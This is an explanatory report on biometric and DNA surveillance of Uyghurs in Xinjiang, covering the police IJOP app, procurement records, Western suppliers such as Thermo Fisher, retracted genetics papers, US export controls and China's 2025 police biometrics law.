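In 2018 researchers took DNA samples from 612 Uyghurs in Tumxuk, a Bingtuan settlement in western Xinjiang. They published the results in the journal *Human Genetics* in April 2019. Wee (2019) reported in the New York Times article *China Uses DNA to Map Faces, With Help From the West* that the chief forensic scientist at the Ministry of Public Security was a co-author.

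The study tested whether gene variants already linked to face shape could predict the distances between 17 points on 3D images of the participants' faces. Eight variants had a detectable effect. Together they explained at most about 6 percent of the variation in any measurement, which is far too little to produce a recognizable picture of someone's face.

Phenotyping was better at predicting broad traits than faces. In 2015, police in North Carolina arrested a man for two murders after DNA from the crime scene pointed to fair skin, dark hair and brown or hazel eyes. He later pleaded guilty. But DNA does not show a person's age or weight, and the predicted faces Wee described were often too smooth or indistinct to resemble the real ones. Such images lack the small differences that a face search depends on. A rough picture of a Uyghur man could match thousands of men, which is why some ethicists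 feared that police would use it to round up people who looked similar.

In 2025 researchers in China described Difface, an AI model that generates a three-dimensional face from DNA. They developed it with paired DNA and face data from 9,674 Han Chinese people. Other researchers are still looking for the genes that shape the face, and *A Consistent Feature Screening Approach for Tensor Responses* (2026) applies a new statistical method to that problem. It is easier to generate a realistic face than one accurate enough to identify the right person among millions, and there is no public evidence that Xinjiang police can identify people this way.

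The police may not have much use for DNA phenotyping either. Peter Claes, an imaging specialist at the Catholic University of Leuven, told Wee that he would first look for a direct match in the national database and try to predict a face only if there was none. The police would need to do this less often if they held more residents' profiles.

### Why one ID number matters

A biometric match shows only that two samples probably came from the same person. To name that person, police need the national ID number that links the records. Human Rights Watch found that police databases link voiceprints to this number, and through it to a person's ethnicity, home address and hotel records. A recorded voice could therefore lead police to someone's home, and a face scan at a checkpoint could bring up a travel ban. It is unclear whether an ordinary officer can see every type of record in one search.

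Linked records also help police correct errors. In the illustration above, a face search returned 200 wrong candidates. If police also had an iris scan with the same false-match rate, and the two errors were independent, they could expect only 0.002 wrong candidates to pass both tests. Linking records also makes evasion harder, because police can still identify a person by face or iris if they leave their phone and ID card at home.

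Even an accurate match can lead to unfair treatment, because it brings up whatever the police have written about the person. Human Rights Watch's 2019 study *China's Algorithms of Repression* quotes a man who moved freely for a week after police released him from detention, and then set off an alarm at a shopping mall. Police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should avoid public places. Another man said that his relatives' ID cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the authorities detained him. These alarms apparently went off because of the list, not because the machines had misidentified anyone.

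### What the IJOP uses

The IJOP, the system that sends police their instructions, receives data from cameras, some of which have face recognition, and from checkpoints, visitor registration systems and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also appears to draw on records of package deliveries, electricity use and visits to gas stations.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app, dated November 2017, and had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineer it to find out what the system did with this information. The central system used the app to send an officer a description of a person, vehicle or event to investigate. The officer checked it, often by questioning the person or their relatives, and then recorded on a form whether the case needed further police investigation.

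Most of the alerts concerned everyday behavior. They flagged people who had left their registered area, stayed abroad "too long", used an unusual amount of electricity or had a phone that the system could no longer locate. They also flagged cases where the person buying gas was not the car's registered owner. Much of the system seemed to follow simple "if this, then that" rules.

Biometrics had a smaller role. The app could compare a face with an ID photo, and its data form had a field for blood type. It also alerted officers when a wanted person passed a checkpoint. The system could recognize the person by face, ID card or phone. The code listed three possible responses: collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

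Human Rights Watch does not describe any alert triggered by DNA or a voiceprint. This is good evidence that neither was central to the app in 2017, but it does not rule out a connection elsewhere. The researchers could not log in, examine the central system or reconstruct every page of the app.

The Ürümqi files show a similar reliance on social and phone data. In one case the IJOP flagged a WeChat group that offered free travel for police to investigate, because many members were relatives of detainees. Police picked up one Uyghur man who had never heard of the group and had no criminal record, but they still sent his phone for inspection and put his household under watch. Byler saw signs in the files from 2018 and 2019 that automation was growing, especially in face recognition, so the 2017 app may understate the later role of biometrics.

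### What police have bought since 2020

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a September study for the Washington research group C4ADS, used government purchasing records to examine surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It found that police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology.

C4ADS examined 112,077 records from Xinjiang, dated September 2020 to April 2025, and another 21,572 from the Bingtuan, according to the Newsweek newsletter *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "biometrics", and flagged contracts containing at least two, which made it less likely to count ordinary orders for school computers or traffic lights.

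Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that a study flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang. Police bureaus were the listed buyers in 55 of them, or about 15 percent, though police could still be the largest single group of buyers. The World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization, says in its summary of the study that 135 Xinjiang contracts mentioned technology for collecting biometric data (webindia123, *WUC weekly brief highlights Chinas surveillance, Uyghur rights concerns*, 2026).

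One of the phrases C4ADS searched for was "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". Tatlow and Feng present it as a term that Chinese officials use, but they do not say how many Xinjiang contracts contain it. The phrase describes sorting people by ethnicity rather than finding a named person.

The contracts show that government bodies in Xinjiang kept buying biometric technology long after the 2017 collection drive, but not whether the new systems search the faces, irises, voices or DNA that officials collected then. C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites, so the true number of purchases could be higher.

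## How did suppliers, scientists and governments respond?

Thermo Fisher, which made eight of the 12 DNA sequencers in the 2016 police order, stopped selling human identification products in Xinjiang in 2019. Resellers kept supplying its products to the police there, and the company still sells to police elsewhere in China. Journals have retracted at least 25 papers about people in China after ethical complaints. Most of the retractions came in 2024. The United States has restricted exports to the Xinjiang police since October 2019. China has changed its law to let police take biometrics in minor cases. There is no public sign that the authorities have deleted the Xinjiang data.

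### Thermo Fisher

Human Rights Watch wrote to Thermo Fisher in 2017 about police DNA collection in China. The company replied that it could not monitor the use of all its products and expected customers to follow regulations and industry standards. It did not answer a second letter, according to a 2024 opinion piece by Maya Wang, then acting China director at Human Rights Watch, and Yves Moreau, the Leuven biologist who had commented on the sequencer order. The company's answer is reasonable for general laboratory instruments, which can end up anywhere, but weaker for kits designed to identify people, especially when the buyer is a police bureau.

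In February 2019 Thermo Fisher announced that it would stop selling human identification technology in Xinjiang, citing "fact-specific assessments" and its ethics code. US politicians, especially Senator Marco Rubio, had been pushing for a crackdown on such sales, Fortune (2019) reported. But the company had a lot to lose in China, which brought in about a tenth of its $20.9 billion revenue in 2017. Human Rights Watch wanted the company to go further, as Richardson (2019) wrote in *Thermo Fisher’s necessary, but insufficient, decision to halt genetic ID tech*.

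American DNA equipment continued to reach the police in Xinjiang. The New York Times' *China Still Buys American DNA Equipment for Xinjiang Despite Blocks* (2021) describes ten contracts and procurement documents in which Chinese firms sold them Thermo Fisher equipment. Eight police agencies paid at least $521,165 between May 2019 and June 2021. One of the last sales, for $40,563, was to the police in Korla, where the government had planned a biological database in 2017.

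Thermo Fisher said that it had a "multi-level purchasing process" to prevent such sales, and that neither the distributors nor the buyers in the documents were in its system. That may well be true, since the documents do not show how the resellers got the goods. But Moreau, who does not speak Chinese, had found several of the contracts by searching online in the evening, and he asked why the company had not found them first. Surya Deva, a member of the UN working group on business and human rights, suggested that suppliers ban resale to the Xinjiang police in their contracts. The sales in the documents total about 6 percent of the $8.7 million order from 2016. The halt in sales may have cut off most of the supply, or the police may have needed less once they had the machines.

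Something similar happened in Tibet. In August 2022, police there agreed to buy more than $160,000 worth of Thermo Fisher kits and sequencer parts through a broker, according to The Intercept's *Tibetan Police Bought Thermo Fisher DNA Equipment, Chinese Government Documents Show*. The company said it followed rigorous export policies and would review the deals. In January 2023, it told US lawmakers it was confident that police in Tibet were using its products for casework and forensics.

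Thermo Fisher decided in mid-2023 to stop selling DNA kits in Tibet, "based on a number of factors" that it did not specify. The halt covered both direct sales and sales to third parties, according to *ThermoFisher*, a campaign page by Students for Free Tibet. When the news came out in January 2024, the company still maintained that its sales had been consistent with routine forensic work for an area of that size, Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* reports. That claim is hard to assess without sales figures, but Dirks estimates that DNA was collected from at least a quarter of Tibet's population, which goes far beyond routine casework.

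Critics objected that Thermo Fisher was treating a national program as a problem in only two regions. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an immediate end to sales of DNA collection kits anywhere in China. Wang and Moreau pointed to police plans for a database that could identify every man in the country. They wrote that national police databases might hold more than 140 million profiles, about 10 percent of the population, up from the 80 million reported in 2019. They wanted the company to pay for independent audits of its Chinese customers, publish the results, and stop selling to police, courts and forensic laboratories until it had done so.

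The Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reports that until reporters contacted Thermo Fisher in August 2025, the company's website advertised kits for use with China's national DNA database and described them as suited to people in China, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The site also featured a police researcher who had spoken in 2016 about using the kits to identify Uyghurs and Manchus. Thermo Fisher replied that its kits worked across diverse populations but could not distinguish particular ethnic groups.

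The company's answer and the advertisement can both be accurate. A kit can produce reliable profiles from Uyghurs without showing that a donor is Uyghur. The researcher's talk is harder to reconcile with the answer, because it was about identifying ethnic groups. Thermo Fisher was also still promoting kits to police outside Xinjiang and Tibet, including at a trade show in 2025. (The Associated Press dates the Xinjiang halt to 2021, but coverage from the time puts it in February 2019.)

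### Other suppliers

ChinaFile found that in 2015 the Bingtuan police planned to buy a DNA system made by Promega, a Wisconsin company, through its authorized distributor in Xinjiang. In 2021 Promega said it had no customers or distributors in the region. By then the Xinjiang police had signed four agreements with Chinese firms selling Promega products, the most recent in May 2021.

The Associated Press found a much longer list of companies. Chinese police DNA laboratories stored genetic data using Dell and Microsoft products. Hitachi advertised sequencers to police in 2021. Intel said in 2019 that it was working with Hisign to improve the fingerprint readers made by Hisign, which sold to the Xinjiang police. Intel later told reporters that it had had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024. Losing one American supplier would therefore probably do little more than inconvenience the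 police, particularly as they had already bought some sequencers from Chinese makers.

### Kenneth Kidd and the Uyghur samples

Police scientists also got help from foreign researchers. Kenneth Kidd, a Yale University geneticist, accepted an expenses-paid trip to Beijing in 2010 from scientists at the Ministry of Public Security. There he met Li Caixia, the chief forensic physician at the ministry's Institute of Forensic Science. In December 2014 she began an 11-month stay at his laboratory, after which she returned to Beijing with DNA samples. Kidd told the New York Times that he had understood this as an exchange for joint research.

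Kidd's samples were useful because researchers must compare Uyghurs with other people to find the genetic variants that set Uyghurs apart. In 2014 ministry researchers published a method for telling ethnic groups apart, using DNA from 40 Uyghurs and samples of other groups from Kidd's laboratory. A 2017 patent application also relied on his samples, along with the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalog of human genetic variation. The applicants said the method would help police infer where a suspect came from. Paul Flicek, who helped run the catalog, saw "no obvious problem" with using its unrestricted data for that purpose.

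Chinese government researchers also contributed the data of 2,143 Uyghurs to the Allele Frequency Database (ALFRED), a public database that Kidd ran with some funding from the US Department of Justice. ALFRED records the frequency of genetic variants in more than 700 populations, so it is for comparing groups, not finding a named person.

Kidd said he had not known how the ministry was using his material and had believed that its scientists obtained informed consent. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, said nobody should be in a database without express consent, and it was unclear whether the Uyghurs had volunteered. An earlier patent application, from 2013, gives some reason for doubt, because the researchers said police had supplied some of their 95 Uyghur samples. They said other donors had volunteered.

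Li's stay in Kidd's laboratory ended before the health checks began, and no published evidence links his samples or the ALFRED records to Physicals for All. The case against the exchange is that it helped police scientists develop ways to sort people by ethnicity. Kidd's trust in their consent procedures would have been easier to defend if the donors had been free to refuse. Gulbahar Hatiwaji, a Uyghur detained from 2017 to 2019, told the New York Times that "we had no right to ask" and that staff took her blood five or six times in detention.

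### Resignations and retractions

Moreau set up an automated search for papers on ethically sensitive topics. In early 2021 it found 18 in *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a journal published by the American company Wiley. According to The Intercept (2021), some described genetic differences between ethnic groups, which can help police interpret DNA matches, and he suspected that others used samples taken without proper consent. One listed an author from Tibet's police authority. He wrote to the editor in chief that March. Eight members of the editorial board resigned the same year, dismayed at how slowly the journal was responding.

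The journal took almost three years to act. In February 2024 it retracted 18 papers, citing "inconsistencies" between the consent documents and the research, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. RNA News' *Genetics journal retracts 17 papers from China due to human rights concerns* gives 17, but 18 matches the number Moreau had flagged.

Other publishers had retracted papers earlier, one or two at a time. In 2021 *Human Genetics* retracted the study that tried to link the faces of Uyghurs in Tumxuk to their genes, and the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* withdrew another paper that listed Li as an author. That December *Human Genetics* retracted a third paper because its editors doubted the consent process. Three of the paper's authors, including both lead authors, agreed to the retraction, according to The Intercept (2021).

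| Retraction | Papers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Study of Chinese ethnic minorities, 2020 | 1 | Retraction Watch |
| *Human Genetics* and *International Journal of Legal Medicine*, August and September 2021 | 2 | Center for Genetics and Society |
| *Human Genetics*, December 2021 | 1 | The Intercept |
| *BMC Public Health*, August 2023 | 1 | Nature |
| Elsevier paper on Uyghur DNA, 2023 | 1 | Radio Free Asia |
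| *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, February 2024 | 18 | Pesquisa FAPESP |
| 2022 paper from the publisher PLOS | 1 | Pesquisa FAPESP |

These add up to 25, which is a minimum. South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* (2021) reports more withdrawals by Springer Nature, the publisher of *Human Genetics*, than the table includes. The reasons for withdrawal varied. Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020) quotes a notice stating that the researchers had no approval from their ethics committee, although their article said they did. The *BMC Public Health* study had approval from a university in Xinjiang, but the journal judged it inadequate.

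The Elsevier paper had an author jointly affiliated with Xinjiang Police College, according to Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*. Moreau told Retraction Watch that more than 100 papers on the forensic genetics of Tibetans and Muslim minorities also had a co-author from the Chinese police, so journals have retracted only a fraction of the work he objects to. In 2024 more than 50 papers were still under investigation, according to The Independent.

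Geneticists disagree about what should happen to the data behind such papers. A German database, YHRD, holds partial Y-chromosome profiles of Uyghur and Tibetan men, without names. Forensic scientists use it to judge how rare a profile is, and its results are biased if it leaves populations out. In Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024), Maria De Ungria, a population geneticist in the Philippines, says that if Uyghurs do not want their DNA in the database, scientists have to respect that. Martin Zieger, a forensic geneticist in Bern, would remove data when a journal retracts the paper for lack of consent, but not because of a statement by a community. His rule is easier to apply, but it depends on journals, which can take three years to decide. Neither approach affects the samples that police hold in China.

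### US export controls

On October 9, 2019, the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, which meant that exports to them needed a license. Twenty were government bodies: the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, 18 bureaus under it and Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition companies Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, and iFlytek, which supplied voice collection systems.

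The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), bases the listings on human rights abuses in a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Muslim minorities. Biometric collection could count as high-technology surveillance, but the notice does not name it as a ground or mention DNA or the health checks.

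In mid-2020 the Commerce Department added the Institute of Forensic Science, Li's employer, and two subsidiaries of the Chinese genetics company BGI to the list. For the BGI subsidiaries, it cited genetic analysis that it said furthered the repression of Uyghurs. It added three more BGI units in March 2023. BGI has denied any part in human rights abuses. In November 2023 the department removed the institute from the list under a deal in which China would help curb the fentanyl trade.

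Suppliers need a license to provide a listed body with any product covered by US export rules, whether that body is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. The department presumes that it will refuse a license for most products, but it decides case by case on a few categories, including some medical products. The rule also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese reseller needs a license to pass American DNA kits to a listed police bureau. However, US officials have little power over a reseller in Ürümqi, and the manufacturer may not know about the sale.

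The 2019 notice also does not list individual county police bureaus, although the 2017 guidelines required county police to make the DNA profiles, so an exporter would have to judge whether a county bureau counts as part of a listed one. Tibet's police were not on the list when they bought their kits in 2022, and a US congressional commission later asked for them to be added, according to Biometric Update's *Thermo Fisher DNA identifiers at issue in call for new China sanctions*.

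Older US law is even narrower. After the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, Congress barred sales of weapons and fingerprinting devices to Chinese police, but not DNA equipment, which the police had little use for at the time. Wang and Moreau note that since 2022 the Commerce Department has had the power to control exports to foreign security services in general. They want it to use that power for DNA identification technology, so that it would no longer need to list police bureaus one by one.

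The controls have had some effect. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until sanctions were imposed, according to the Associated Press.

Cheaper chips are harder to control. US rules restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to any Chinese buyer, but face recognition for one building does not need chips that powerful. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (May 2026) examines a 2024 contract for a vocational school run by the Bingtuan. The system uses American processors, graphics cards and face recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew. Its chips fall below the export-control threshold, and the contract included the technology even though the Bingtuan itself was under sanctions.

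Lowering the threshold would catch more chips, but it would also catch a vast number of ordinary computers, and it would not stop smuggling. In a September 2026 study, C4ADS found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, some through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. In May it recommended checking where sensitive exports end up after shipment and making exporters more clearly liable. Such checks could be difficult in Xinjiang, where inspectors would need the cooperation of the authorities they were checking on.

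In April 2026 China introduced rules that let it penalize foreign companies for complying with Western export controls on Chinese organizations, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief*.

### Chinese law on police biometrics

In January 2017 the Chinese government sought comment on a draft revision of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers offenses too minor to be crimes. The draft would have let police take biometrics in such cases. The revision stalled until August 2023, when legislators first debated it, and they passed it on June 27, 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

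The 2023 version of the provision let police compel people to give samples, and legal experts called it too vague, according to South China Morning Post's *China seeks to expand police power to collect biological information*. The next draft kept the provision but required consent from victims, according to The East is Read's *Law professors attempt to push back expansion of police powers*.

Since January 1, 2026, Article 102 has allowed police to take portraits, fingerprints, blood, urine and other biological samples from people who have committed minor offenses, if necessary to establish certain characteristics or the person's physical condition. The head of the department handling the case must approve. Police may not take the same data twice, and they need consent from a victim or the victim's guardian to take the victim's data. The final article leaves out the explicit power to compel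 people to comply, but offenders probably cannot refuse, because only victims' data requires consent.

Another article bans police from selling the data or using it for purposes unrelated to public order or crime. Police could still search a blood sample from a minor case against unsolved crimes. The articles on biometric data set no deadline for deleting it and do not name iris scans or voiceprints. A separate draft police law from December 2016 named both, but only for criminal suspects, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Mulls New Laws to Boost Police Powers, 'Authority'*.

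The new law makes it easier for police to take DNA from someone they have stopped for a petty offense, but it still requires a case, so it does not authorize taking DNA from everyone aged 12 to 65. The legal basis for the Xinjiang collection is therefore as doubtful as it was in 2017, unless the authorities rely on their broad counter-terrorism powers.

### Whether the authorities still have the data

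No government body has announced deleting the face, iris, voice or DNA data collected in Xinjiang, and no published document records a deletion. Under the 2017 guidelines, police were to fill gaps in the records whenever residents came in on hukou business, which suggests that the authorities meant to keep the data.

The most recent evidence of how biometric data is used is indirect. C4ADS concluded in May 2026 that data centers in Xinjiang process biometric and behavioral data to target ethnic minorities. China Telecom Xinjiang, a subsidiary of a state-owned company under US sanctions, runs at least four data centers there and has contracts with the Bingtuan. Government records show that the region has digitized its medical, school and court systems, and that signs of ethnic identity can trigger surveillance. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press in 2025 that it used surveillance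 technology to fight terrorism and crime and did not target any ethnicity.

C4ADS does not trace any particular set of samples, so its findings cannot show whether the blood cards still exist or whether police have profiled more of them. Police probably kept the 2017 records when they built new systems, because the records would be expensive to replace.

Outsiders rely heavily on documents that local officials put online, and may find it harder to learn more under a secrecy regulation for Xinjiang. According to Human Rights in China, the regulation took effect on March 1, 2026, requires grassroots Party branches to appoint liaison officers, and calls for AI and big data to monitor the flow of information.
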